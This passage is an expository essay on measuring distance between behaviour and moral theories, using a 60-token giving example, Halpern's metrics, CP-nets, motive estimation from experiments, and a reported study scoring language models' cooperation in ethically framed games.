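# Measuring how far behaviour departs from a moral theory when motives and rules are hidden

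## The measurement problem and a worked example

A moral theory says which actions are permissible in which situations, and why. Measuring how far behaviour departs from such a theory means putting a number on the gap between what an agent does and what the theory permits. The agent may be a person, an institution or a computer program. No single field covers the whole problem. Moral philosophers work out what the theories require, choice theorists study how options, preferences and choices fit together mathematically, experimental economists collect data on choices, and researchers in machine ethics want artificial agents to choose acceptably.

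An observer sees a person's choices and little else, which makes it hard to measure how far those choices depart from a moral theory. Suppose someone gives £100 to a flood appeal. The observer can't see her motive, i.e. what she cares about in choosing. She may have cared about the victims, felt bound by duty or wanted her colleagues to notice. Her rule, the procedure by which she turns a situation into a choice, is also hidden. She may have compared six charities, or she may give the same sum to every appeal that reaches her. Donors with the same motive can give different amounts if their rules differ, and donors with opposite motives can give the same amount.

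Agents also differ in their motives, so an observer cannot work out one agent's motive and assume that everybody shares it. In *Giving According to GARP* (GARP is a consistency condition on choices), Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student, and varied what a token was worth to each. Forty students kept everything in every decision, 25 always equalised the two payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whichever of the two would get more for them. The other 100 fitted none of these patterns exactly. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) estimates preferences separately for each of 96 people who had played games about cooperating, trusting and refusing unequal offers, and also reports that they differ substantially. Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Jointly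 Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses fifteen choice tests, several of which involve dividing tokens with a passive recipient.

### What the distance might compare

The phrase "distance from a moral theory" is ambiguous, because a theory has several parts and so does an agent.

The simplest way to measure the departure is to compare the agent's acts with the theory's verdicts. A theory sorts the acts open to an agent into permissible and impermissible ones, and Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, call the full set of these verdicts the theory's deontic content. An observer who knows the deontic content and the agent's options can tell whether an act was permissible by observing the act alone, without knowing the agent's motives or other mental states.

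A more demanding comparison is between the theory's reasons and the agent's motives. For Dietrich and List, a theory's reasons consist of a function that picks out which properties of the options matter in each situation, and a relation that specifies which sets of those properties outweigh others. In a utilitarian theory, the properties that matter are amounts of total welfare, and more outweighs less. An agent's motives can be described in the same way. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe an agent by the properties that are salient to them in a situation and by a preference over bundles of such properties. Their example is a shopper who chooses a yoghurt by its flavour, fat and sweeteners and ignores whether it was made sustainably. If sustainability is what matters in a moral theory, the shopper's motives are far from that theory even when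 the yoghurt they choose happens to be sustainable and the act is therefore faultless.

We can also compare the theory's procedure with the agent's rule, but it is less clear which procedure to attribute to the theory. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do, and argued that critics who found utilitarianism impractical had confused the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences), Bentham did not expect anyone to work through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement. Most consequentialists offer overall utility only as the standard of rightness. Many add that people ought not to calculate utilities in most circumstances, because they are too likely to miscalculate. A person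 who never calculates may therefore be deciding exactly as the theory recommends. The recommended procedure may also vary with the person, so a careful calculator and a careless one could have reason to decide differently in the same situation under the same theory.

### Writing down verdicts and behaviour

The verdicts have a standard formal expression. Dietrich and List write K for a context in which an agent must choose, and [K] for the set of options available in it. A rightness function R assigns to each context K a permissible set R(K), which contains the options in [K] that the theory permits. R(K) may contain every available option, leaving the agent free to choose any of them, or exactly one, which the agent is then required to choose. It may also be empty. For example, a strict theory that permits only acts violating nobody's rights permits nothing when every available act violates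 somebody's, and the agent then faces a moral dilemma. Any measure of departure needs a convention for that case, since no act could have complied.

The function takes the whole context as its input because the same option can be permissible in one context and impermissible in another. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest may not take the biggest piece of cake available. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. Once the big piece has gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so only the small one is permissible. An observer who sees the guest take the medium piece therefore has to know what else was on the plate to tell whether the guest was polite. No fixed ranking of the pieces from best to worst reproduces these verdicts, which matters when trying to measure departures by how far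 down a ranking the agent has gone.

The corresponding object on the agent's side is a behaviour profile, which gives the probability P(x | K) of each response x in each context K. Within one context the probabilities add up to 1. Choice theorists often use a simpler object, a choice function, which lists the options an agent chooses in a context without saying how often. The probabilities matter when an agent's choices vary within a context. Somebody who gives away all their tokens half the time and none the other half has the same average gift as somebody who always gives half, but the two never give the same amount, and a theory may permit one profile and forbid the other. An observer cannot see a profile directly and has only a finite number of choices drawn from it.

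"Distance" has an exact meaning in mathematics too. A metric d assigns to any two things x and y, taken from some collection, a number d(x, y) that is never negative, and it satisfies three conditions:

- d(x, y) = 0 if x and y are the same thing, and only then;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so that the distance is the same in both directions;
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so that a detour through y never shortens the way from x to z.

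A pseudometric keeps the conditions on symmetry and detours, and the distance from a thing to itself is still 0, but the distance between two different things may also be 0. Difference in height is only a pseudometric on people, since two people can be equally tall.

Both notions apply to theories as well as to behaviour. For instance, *Social choice using moral metrics* (Halpern, 2021) proposes a metric among moral systems. But if theories include their reasons, a distance based only on their verdicts is at most a pseudometric, because two theories may agree on every verdict and explain the verdicts differently. Comparing a theory with an agent raises a further problem, because R(K) is a set of options and P(x | K) is a list of probabilities. They do not belong to one collection, and neither definition above covers how to compare them. Whoever measures the distance has to choose a method,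 and that choice is partly moral.

### Sixty tokens

In a small example, a person has 60 tokens and a stranger has none. Each token the person keeps is worth 1 to them, and each token they give is worth p to the stranger. The person faces this decision three times, with p = 1/2, p = 1 and p = 2. The options in each context are to give any whole number of tokens from 0 to 60. A person who gives g tokens ends up with 60 − g, and the stranger ends up with p × g.

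The set-up follows an experiment by Andreoni and Miller, in which students filled in statements that told them to divide 60 tokens and what each token was worth if kept or passed on. (Their "price of giving" is 1/p, so a high p means a low price.) All three situations occur in their experiment, up to a change of units. On average, the students passed 12.7 tokens when a passed token was worth half as much as a kept one, 14.6 when the two were worth the same, and 19.4 when a passed token was worth twice as much.

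The first theory requires the giver to maximise the sum of the two payoffs. The sum is (60 − g) + pg, which simplifies to 60 + (p − 1)g, so the required gift depends on the sign of p − 1. With p = 1/2, each token given away lowers the sum by half a unit, so the theory requires a gift of 0. With p = 2, each token given away raises the sum by 1, so the theory requires a gift of all 60. With p = 1, the sum is always 60, so the theory permits any gift. The 11 students who always favoured the higher-value recipient therefore all complied with the theory when the values were equal, although their choices differed: six kept everything, three split the tokens evenly, one gave everything away, and one split a pot of six dollars but kept a pot of ten.

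A second theory, which economists call maximin, requires the giver to make the worse-off person as well off as possible. Giving another token raises the lower payoff while the stranger has less, but reduces it once the giver has less. The best gift therefore makes the payoffs equal, so 60 − g = pg, or g = 60/(1 + p). That comes to 40 tokens with p = 1/2 (each person ends with 20), 30 with p = 1 (each ends with 30) and 20 with p = 2 (each ends with 40). The gift shrinks as giving becomes more productive, because fewer tokens are needed to bring the stranger level with the giver, whereas the gift required by the sum-maximising theory grows.

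Both derivations assume that payoffs in tokens represent how well off the two people are, which is not part of the theories themselves. If the stranger were destitute and the giver rich, half a unit might do more good for the stranger than a whole unit would for the giver, and in that case a utilitarian would want the giver to hand over the tokens even at p = 1/2. The example sets such facts aside, but an observer of real donors would have to take them into account.

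Suppose four people make the three decisions, and each would make the same gift every time the situation recurred. Their behaviour profiles then put probability 1 on a single number.

| | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-maximising theory permits | 0 | 0 to 60 | 60 |
| Maximin theory permits | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Ana gives | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Ben gives | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Cal gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
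| Dee gives | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Ana gives more as her gifts become more productive, and so does Dee, though her giving rises less steeply. Each gives away 90 tokens in total over the three decisions. Ben keeps everything when giving is wasteful and evens out the payoffs when it is not. Cal gives nothing, like the 40 students in the experiment who kept every token.

Cal nevertheless meets the sum-maximising theory in two situations out of three. With p = 1/2, the theory requires him to give nothing, and he gives nothing. With p = 1, it permits all 61 possible gifts, so any gift complies. The theory requires him to give up tokens only with p = 2, and there he gives 0 instead of 60. An observer who left out that situation would find that Cal agreed perfectly with the theory, even though he may never have heard of it. Ben meets the theory in the same two situations, so a simple count of agreements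 scores the two equally, although Ben gives half his tokens at p = 1 and Cal gives none.

Several motives could explain Cal's conduct. He may care only for himself, which is the obvious explanation, but he may also be saving for his brother's medical bills or doubt that the experimenter will pass the tokens on. His rule is just as hard to identify, because "keep everything" and "work out which gift leaves me richest" produce the same three zeros. The same problem arises with agents whose gifts are always permissible. Somebody who follows the crude rule "give everything if the stranger gets more for a token than I do, otherwise keep everything" gives 0, 0 and 60. The sum-maximising theory permits all three gifts, even though the person has never added two payoffs together.

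There are three views of what an observer can measure in such a case. On the first, the observer can measure only how far acts depart from the theory's verdicts, so Cal's gifts of 0 at p = 1/2 and p = 1 comply with the sum-maximising theory whatever his motives. On the second, the observer should use the whole pattern of choices to estimate what Cal cares about, then measure how far those motives are from the theory. The third view is that no amount of observed conduct can show whether an agent adheres to a moral theory, since an agent can do everything the theory requires for unrelated reasons.

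## Comparing conduct with the theory's verdicts alone

If the motive behind an act does not affect whether it is right or wrong, an observer who cannot see motives can still judge the act. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the motive has much to do with the worth of the agent but nothing to do with the morality of the action. He wrote that someone who saves a fellow creature from drowning does what is morally right, whether they act from duty or hope to be paid. He estimated that 99% of people's actions come from motives other than duty, and he saw nothing wrong with that as long as duty does not condemn the acts. Mill was defending utilitarianism, and his argument is weaker for theories that make the motive part of what morality requires, as Kant's and Aristotle's do in different ways.

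J. Llewelyn Davies, a clergyman, objected with the case of a tyrant who pulls an enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill replied, in a footnote to the 1864 edition, that the tyrant performs a different act from an ordinary rescuer, because the tyrant's rescue is only the first step of something far worse. For Mill, the morality of an act depends on the intention, i.e. what the agent wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it. Someone on the beach would see the same rescue in both cases and could tell them apart only by watching what happened afterwards. Observers who leave out motives therefore still need a record of conduct long enough to show what the agent was doing.

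Another practical argument is that an outsider can check acts. An auditor can compare a charity's payments with its stated purposes, but has no comparable record of why the trustees approved the payments. If the auditor gave credit for good motives, the trustees would have a reason to claim them. Comparing acts with verdicts also lets the auditor assess people, companies and computer programs in the same way, without deciding whether a company or a program has motives.

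This comparison needs very little from the theory. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, describe an act by the values of several variables and write the theory as a set of constraints on those values. An act that breaks a constraint is impermissible. If several acts satisfy all the constraints, each is permissible, and if only one does, it is obligatory. A computer can therefore find the permissible set R(K) for the situation by solving the constraints. The constraints are hard to write, however. Loreggia and colleagues point out that Kant's criteria for sorting acts look nothing like a list of forbidden combinations of variable values, and they suggest writing separate constraints for separate areas of life.

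### Moral systems as black boxes

Halpern offers the most general framework for turning such comparisons into distances. He developed it for social choice, the study of how to combine many people's views into a collective decision. Most methods in that field use simple structures such as rankings. He wanted a geometry in which whole sets of moral views have positions, to see which ones lie close together and to test existing methods against the result.

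Halpern treats a moral system as a black box, considering only the situation that goes in and the response that comes out. He assumes that if an observer puts the same situation in many times, the share of each response settles at a fixed value as the sample grows. A behaviour profile then describes the system completely, and it contains no motives. A person who splits 60 tokens evenly out of fairness and a person who does it out of habit are the same black box.

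The convergence assumption is strong for real agents. People remember what they did last time, get tired of giving or learn that the stranger was rich, and a developer may update a program between two samples. The observer can sometimes handle this by including the history in the situation, so that "asked for the first time" and "asked for the tenth time" are different inputs. But the more history a situation includes, the less often it recurs, and the observer can't estimate frequencies from a situation that occurs only once.

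The framework also needs a weight P(S) for each situation S, with the weights adding up to 1, and a distance between responses. The weights determine how much a disagreement in one situation counts towards the total. For gifts of tokens, an obvious distance is the difference in tokens, so a gift of 20 is 10 away from a gift of 30. Other responses have no ready-made scale. If the possible responses are telling the truth, staying silent and lying, somebody has to decide whether silence is halfway between the other two. In criminal sentencing, which Halpern uses as an example, the distance between two prison terms can be measured in years, but somebody has to choose the distance between a fine and a month in prison.

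When systems respond at random, the observer also has to extend the distance between single responses to a distance between probabilities of responses. A standard choice is the transport distance. It treats each set of probabilities as a heap of sand spread over the possible responses and measures the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. Someone who gives 0 tokens half the time and 60 the other half is then at distance 0 from themselves and 30 from somebody who always gives 30. Drawing one response from each system and averaging the differences would instead put that person 30 tokens away from themselves, because two independent draws differ by 60 half the time.

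There are two ways to get from here to a distance between whole systems. One is to compare the systems situation by situation and average the results using the weights. If A(S) and B(S) stand for the two systems' response probabilities in situation S, and d is the distance between such probabilities, then

D(A, B) = Σ P(S) × d(A(S), B(S)), summed over all situations S.

The other is to pool each system's responses over all situations first, using the same weights, and then to compare the two pools.

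Pooling across situations can hide departures from a theory, as Dee's gifts in the token example show. In three situations she gives 20, 30 and 40 tokens, where maximin requires 40, 30 and 20. If the situations have equal weight, her gifts and the maximin verdicts have the same pooled distribution. The pooled distance is therefore 0, although she gives the wrong amount in two of the three situations. Comparing each situation separately gives an average distance of (20 + 0 + 20)/3, or about 13.3 tokens.

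The exact match depends on the equal weights. If the situation in which giving is wasteful had a weight of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, the pooled distance would be 5 tokens and the distance by situation 15. With the transport distance, the pooled distance is never larger than the distance by situation, so an observer who pools may miss departures but will not find any that don't exist. Sometimes the observer can only pool, for instance when a charity publishes the sizes of the gifts it received but not which appeal prompted each one. When the observer knows the situation behind each response, comparing by situation is better.

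Halpern also applies the distance to a single person. He treats what someone claims to do, what they do and what they aspire to do as three moral systems, and calls the distances between them hypocrisies. Suppose a judge tells the public that she gives first-time burglars two years, in fact gives them three, and privately believes that one year would be right. Her conduct is then one year from her claims and two years from her ideals, and her claims are one year from her ideals. Because these distances compare her only with herself, they do not measure how far she is from any particular theory of punishment, and a judge with no hypocrisies could still be far from it.

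### From one response to a set of permitted ones

Halpern compares one set of probabilities with another, but a moral theory gives a set of permitted options. Converting that set into probabilities by supposing that a compliant agent picks each option equally often gives bad results, because an agent can comply without using every permitted option. For example, when a token is worth the same to both people, the sum-maximising theory permits all 61 gifts from 0 to 60. A person who always gives 30 would be about 15 tokens away from an agent who spreads their gifts evenly over that range, even though every one of the person's gifts is permissible.

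A better extension is to measure the distance from each response to the nearest permitted one. If w(K) is the weight of context K and P(x | K) is the agent's behaviour profile, the agent's expected distance from the theory is

D(P, R) = Σ w(K) × Σ P(x | K) × min d(x, y),

where the first sum runs over contexts, the second over responses, and the minimum over all options y in R(K). To calculate it:

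1. For each response the agent might give, find the closest option that the theory permits in that context and record the distance. It is 0 if the response itself is permissible.
2. Average these distances within the context, using the probabilities of the responses.
3. Average the results over contexts, using the weights.

This measure stays close to Halpern's framework. It is the transport distance, averaged over situations, between the real agent and the nearest agent who never does anything impermissible. Where the theory requires a single act, there is only one way to comply, so the formula reduces to Halpern's comparison by situation.

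With equal weights, and distance in tokens, the four people in the example come out as follows.

| | Average distance from sum-maximising theory | Average distance from maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (10, 30, 50) | 6.7 | 20 |
| Ben (0, 30, 20) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Cal (0, 0, 0) | 20 | 30 |
| Dee (20, 30, 40) | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Unlike a count of agreements, the average distance separates Ben from Cal under the sum-maximising theory, because Ben gives 20 of the 60 tokens required at p = 2 and Cal gives none. Ben and Dee behave differently but get identical figures under both theories, because Ben gets one gift wrong by 40 tokens and Dee gets two wrong by 20 each. Whether one large departure is as bad as two half its size is a moral question, and using plain token differences assumes without argument that it is.

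Many different agents comply fully with a permissive theory, and all of them are at distance 0 from it, so the measure is not a metric and shouldn't be one.

### When a theory permits everything or nothing

In a context where every option is permissible, every agent is at distance 0. This is correct for that context, but it can lower an agent's average. The sum-maximising theory permits every option when tokens are worth the same to both people, so everyone's average includes one zero whatever they chose. If the observer averages over only the other two contexts, Ana's distance from the theory rises from 6.7 to 10, Ben's and Dee's from 13.3 to 20, and Cal's from 20 to 30. The order of the four people stays the same.

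Comparisons between theories are less stable. Maximin requires a specific gift in all three situations, so Ben's distance from maximin remains 13.3. He is equally far from both theories when all three situations are included, but closer to maximin when the observer counts only the situations in which a theory forbids something. Neither convention is wrong, since including the situations in which a theory permits everything measures how far an agent strays on average, and excluding them measures how far the agent strays when straying is possible. An observer has to choose a convention before judging which of two theories someone's conduct fits better. If a theory permits everything in every situation, all conduct has distance 0 from it, so the distance gives no information about the agent.

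If a theory permits nothing in some context, which makes that context a moral dilemma, there is no nearest permitted option. Mathematicians usually define the minimum over an empty set as infinite, and by that convention a single dilemma with nonzero weight would put every agent infinitely far from the theory. The observer could leave dilemmas out and rescale the remaining weights, which amounts to holding that nobody can be blamed for failing to do the impossible, or could give every agent the same fixed penalty, which preserves the idea that each of them did something wrong. The fixed penalty doesn't change the order of agents under one theory, but it makes theories with many dilemmas look further from everybody's conduct.

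Neither convention distinguishes an agent who picks the least bad option in a dilemma from one who picks the worst. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know which violations are more serious under the theory. The verdicts alone do not contain this information, because they classify every option in the dilemma as impermissible.

### Scoring language models by how often they cooperate

Researchers who test AI systems often use a simple version of this measure. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine large language models play two games repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In the public goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pool that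 the players share equally.

The games came with one of three stories that made cooperation the ethical choice, or with no moral story. In the first story, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the second, competing firms decide whether to respect users' privacy, and in the third, they decide whether to make a cleaning product safe for the environment. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half of the configurations the model's firm would go bankrupt if its payoff fell too low. Two games, four framings, two opponents and two survival conditions give 32 configurations. Backmann and colleagues ran each one five times per model and gave the models no explicit goal.

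The morality score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, and the average share of the endowment that it contributes in the public goods game. For a theory that permits only full cooperation in every round, the expected distance defined above is 1 minus this score. A defection in the prisoner's dilemma is at distance 1 from the permitted act, and a contribution of 40% in the public goods game is at distance 0.6.

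Averaged over the moral stories, the scores ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o scored 68.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 55.8% and DeepSeek-R1 15.3%. No model cooperated consistently. All nine scored lower in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and lower when they risked bankruptcy. For GPT-4o, the difference between the games is partly due to the scoring, since its public goods score fell markedly when Backmann and colleagues counted only full contributions as moral. Rewording the prompts changed the score by only 1.8 percentage points on average in tests on two models.

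Some of what the score counts as moral conduct would have happened anyway, since the models also cooperated in games without a moral story. GPT-4o-mini did so 32.8% of the time and GPT-4o 20.1%. Adding a moral story raised GPT-4o's score by 48 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 43.5, so GPT-4o-mini had the highest score but did not change the most.

A more serious limitation is that the score fixes a single permissible set, and reasonable theories disagree about what that set should be. Take a month in which 88 customers want to buy the cleaning product. If both firms use the safe formula, each gets 44 customers. If only one uses the harmful formula, it gets 66 and the other 22. If both do, a scandal shrinks the market to 60, and each gets 30. Now consider three theories:

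- A theory that forbids harmful products outright requires the safe formula in every round. The score measures distance from this theory.
- A theory that requires the largest combined profit, and ignores everyone outside the two firms, permits either formula against an opponent who plays safe, because the total is 88 both ways. Against an opponent who cheats it requires the safe formula, which gives a total of 88 instead of 60.
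- A theory of reciprocity requires the safe formula against an opponent who plays safe and permits the harmful one against an opponent who cheats.

A model that always copied its opponent's last move would comply almost perfectly with a theory of reciprocity, but it would score only about 50%, because half of its opponents always defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched its opponent's previous move more closely than any other model, especially when the opponent always defected. Some of the 44 points by which it fell short of a perfect score may therefore reflect retaliation, which a theory of reciprocity would allow. Retaliation lowers the score equally in all three stories, though it is easier to defend in the contract story, where only the partner who cheated suffers, than in the other two, where it harms users or the environment.

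The public goods game raises the same issue more sharply. In the moral versions, the two players split what they put in equally, so contributions move money between them without changing the total. A theory concerned only with the players' combined money would permit any contribution, like the sum-maximising theory at p = 1. A low contribution is wrong because of the contract, the users' privacy or the environment, none of which appears in the payoffs, so the observer has to take the verdicts from the story.

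The score also does not show why a model cooperated. Backmann and colleagues do not interpret the models' behaviour as evidence of genuine moral reasoning or intent. On Mill's view, a measure of acts does not need to show why they were done.

### Comparing orderings instead of acts

Related work in artificial intelligence starts from an agent's preferences instead of its acts. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) represent both the agent's preferences and the ethical principles as conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, and measure the distance between them. A CP-net consists of statements such as "if the meal includes meat, I prefer red wine to white", each of which compares two outcomes that are otherwise identical. One outcome ranks above another if a chain of such statements leads from the better to the worse. Some pairs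 may be unranked because no chain connects them.

*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance between two CP-nets by comparing how they rank each pair of outcomes. A pair adds 0 if both networks rank it the same way or neither ranks it, 1 if they rank it in opposite ways, and a penalty p if only one ranks it. The penalty must be at least 1/2 and less than 1. If it were below 1/2, the distance between two networks could exceed the sum of their distances to a third, and the measure would no longer be a metric. Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one network ranks gives a figure between 0 and 1.

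Suppose an ethical code for donors ranks large gifts above small ones and anonymous gifts above public ones. A donor prefers public gifts to anonymous ones, and she prefers a public gift to be large and an anonymous gift to be small. Her preferences rank the four possible outcomes, from best to worst, as large and public, small and public, small and anonymous, large and anonymous. These outcomes form six pairs, and the code reverses her ranking of four of them. The code and the donor both rank a large public gift above a small public one. Only the donor ranks a large public gift against a small anonymous one. With p = 1/2, the total is 4.5, and the distance is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

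Such calculations soon become impractical, because the number of outcomes doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Loreggia and colleagues show that no fast general method can decide even whether the distance between two networks is zero, unless the famous computer science conjecture that P differs from NP is false. They offer two approximations that avoid listing all the outcomes, with an average error of at most 10% in their experiments. In *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), a neural network learns to estimate the distance from examples. The paper also explains that the problem is difficult partly because changing a single statement can alter the whole ordering, depending on which feature the statement concerns.

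Rossi and Mattei (2019), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe how a decision-making system could use the distance. If the agent's preferences lie within a set threshold of the ethical principles, the system follows the preferences. If they lie further away, it goes down the agent's ordering until it reaches a decision that is within a second threshold of the principles. In experiments by Loreggia and colleagues, conforming to the principles this way did not make decisions significantly worse by the agent's own preferences.

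CP-nets cannot express every theory. They produce one ordering of outcomes, so they cannot reproduce the verdicts on the polite dinner guest unless each outcome includes what else is on the plate. Counting reversed pairs also gives every pair equal weight, including pairs of outcomes the agent will never have to choose between.

The main difficulty for an observer who sees only conduct is that the method needs the agent's preferences as an input. Suppose the donor responds to an appeal that publishes every donor's name. She can choose only the size of her gift, and she gives the large one, which the code ranks higher. Her act is at distance 0 from the code, but her preferences are still 0.75 away from it. An observer who has watched only this appeal does not know that she would have given less anonymously, and so cannot write down her network.

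## Estimating the hidden motives first and then measuring

When an appeal publishes every donor's name, a donor who prefers to give publicly and one who would give the same large sum privately have the same record. A measure that compares their acts with a moral theory's verdicts therefore puts them at the same distance from any theory. On the second view of what an observer can measure, this misses the difference that matters, which is what each donor cares about, so the observer should estimate their motives first.

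People may want to estimate motives first for two different reasons. Some think what counts is whether a person would do what the theory requires in every situation they might meet, so an observer who has seen only a few of those situations has to predict the rest. Others think, with Dietrich and List, that a theory consists of reasons as well as verdicts, so somebody who always does the right thing for an unrelated reason still departs from it. For prediction, any model that forecasts well is enough. Measuring a distance between reasons also requires the estimated motives to be the real ones, which is a much stronger requirement because models with different motives can forecast equally well.

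Either way, the observer needs a model. Economists usually write a person's motives as a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number, and assume that the person picks the option with the highest number, perhaps with some random error. The researcher chooses the form of the formula, and the data determine its weights or at least narrow them down.

### A weight on the stranger's payoff

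In the simplest model, a person values their own payoff plus a times the stranger's. Someone who starts with 60 tokens and gives g of them at rate p then has the utility

(60 − g) + a × p × g = 60 + (ap − 1)g.

If ap is greater than 1, each token given away raises this number, so the person gives everything. If ap is less than 1, each token lowers it, so the person gives nothing. If ap is exactly 1, the person is indifferent between all gifts. The sum-maximising theory requires a = 1, which means the giver counts the stranger's payoff as much as their own.

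Cal gave nothing at p = 2, so 2a − 1 is not positive and a is at most 1/2. His other two refusals show only that a is at most 1 and at most 2, so they add nothing. Cal's motives are therefore at least 1/2 away from the sum-maximising theory. His decisions set no maximum distance. The distance is 1 if he is indifferent to the stranger, and more than 1 if he would pay to make the stranger worse off.

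The same formula shows how two people with perfect records can differ. Eve has a = 0.6 and Finn has a = 1. Both keep everything at p = 1/2 and give everything at p = 2. At p = 1 Eve keeps everything, and Finn, who is indifferent, happens to do the same. Both have complied with the theory in all three situations, and any weight from 1/2 to 1 would fit their record. But at p = 1.5 Eve's ap is 0.9, so she gives nothing, while Finn gives all 60 tokens, as the theory requires.

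Someone who prefers to measure acts could reply that the observer should have included *p* = 1.5 among the situations. That is fair when the observer can stage that situation. When they can't, estimating *a* is useful, though here even the estimate is a range that covers both Eve and Finn.

This model does not fit Ana's or Ben's choices. A person with a fixed weight gives everything or nothing unless ap = 1. Ana's gift of 10 tokens at p = 1/2 would require a = 2, her gift of 30 at p = 1 would require a = 1, and her gift of 50 at p = 2 would require a = 1/2. Ben's gifts of 30 tokens at p = 1 and 20 at p = 2 would also require different values of a.

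Ben's gifts are consistent with his putting a weight on the stranger's payoff that depends on who is better off. At p = 1/2 he gives nothing, so his weight while he is ahead is at most 2. At p = 1 he gives until the payoffs are equal, so that weight is at least 1. At p = 2 he again stops when the payoffs are equal, although each further token would bring the stranger 2, so his weight once he falls behind is at most 1/2. The sum-maximising theory requires a weight of 1 throughout, so by its standard Ben cares enough about the stranger while ahead but too little when behind.

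Ana needs a weight that changes gradually. Andreoni and Miller used a formula that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. If x is the giver's payoff and y the stranger's, utility is

(s × x^ρ + (1 − s) × y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number s measures selfishness, and s = 1/2 means that the giver favours neither person. The number ρ, which can't exceed 1, measures how willing the giver is to accept inequality for a larger total. When s = 1/2, the formula gives the sum-maximising theory at ρ = 1 and approaches maximin as ρ falls without limit. For s = 1/2, the best gift makes x/y equal to (1/p)^(1/(1 − ρ)).

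Ana gets 50 and the stranger 5 at p = 1/2, they get 30 each at p = 1, and Ana gets 10 and the stranger 100 at p = 2, so the ratios are 10, 1 and 1/10. Since 2^3.32 is about 10, the formula fits all three gifts with s = 1/2 and ρ of about 0.70. Dee's ratios are 4, 1 and 1/4, which fit s = 1/2 and ρ = 0.5. Judged by their acts, Ana and Dee both keep too much at p = 2, but the estimates suggest that neither favours herself and that both fall short of the sum-maximising theory because they dislike inequality, Dee more than Ana. The formula can't reproduce Ben's gifts, because equal payoffs at both p = 1 and p = 2 would imply maximin, and he would then have given 40 tokens at p = 1/2.

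Motives also have no natural unit. Maximin gives the stranger unlimited weight while the giver is ahead, so if we measure distance by the weight a, everyone with a finite weight is infinitely far from maximin. We could instead use the stranger's share of the giver's total concern, a/(1 + a). Maximin then requires a share of 1, and Ben's share lies between 1/2 and 2/3, so the distance is finite. Both scales describe the same choices, so anyone who reports a distance between motives has to choose a scale, just as anyone who compares acts has to decide how far apart two responses are.

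### Assigning students to the nearest type

Before estimating anything, Andreoni and Miller checked whether their students' choices were consistent enough to come from any sensible utility function. If someone picks outcome A when B was available, and elsewhere picks B when they could have had A with tokens to spare, no such function fits. Of the 176 students, 18 broke these consistency conditions at least once, only three of them by more than a small margin. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random in all eight decisions broke the conditions.

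The 76 students who kept everything, equalised payoffs or favoured the higher-value recipient fitted a simple utility function exactly. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the other 100 to the pattern closest to their choices. This added 43 students to the selfish type and 28.5 to each of the others, with one student split equally between those two. Altogether, 47.2% counted as selfish, 30.4% as equalisers and 22.4% as sum-maximisers. Other ways of grouping the students gave similar results.

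The nearest type is a rough guide to an individual's motives, because it can depend on how the observer measures distance. Ben's gifts differ by an average of 13.3 tokens from both the sum-maximising and the equalising patterns, as before, and by 16.7 from keeping everything. If the observer squares the differences before averaging, so that large gaps count for more, Ben is closest to the selfish type. His estimated motive then changes from a tie between two moral theories to no concern for the stranger, even though his gifts are the same.

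Assigning people to the nearest type also hides how far they are from it. Andreoni and Miller fitted the CES formula to the pooled decisions of each group of inexact students. The near-sum-maximisers had s = 0.58 and ρ = 0.67, whereas the theory requires 0.5 and 1. The near-equalisers had s = 0.65 and ρ = −0.35, which is far from maximin. An observer who treated every student in these groups as a pure type would report no departure from the theory, even though the group estimates show a considerable one.

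The estimates carried over to other experiments to some extent. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, people cooperated about 20% of the time over 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. The estimated preferences implied a rate between 6.25% and 22.4%. The range is wide because the near-sum-maximisers were estimated to be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

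### What people think fair and how much they care

Participants in these experiments did nothing to earn the tokens, so most people would probably agree that an equal split is fair. When people have produced the money themselves, they may disagree about what is fair and also differ in how much they care about fairness. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, designed an experiment to estimate both.

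The 96 participants were first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each received 300 kroner, about 50 US dollars, and could invest up to 200 of it in each of two games. A random draw decided whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. In each game, the student learned what a partner had invested and earned, and proposed a division of the pair's total income. One proposal, chosen at random, determined what the pair received.

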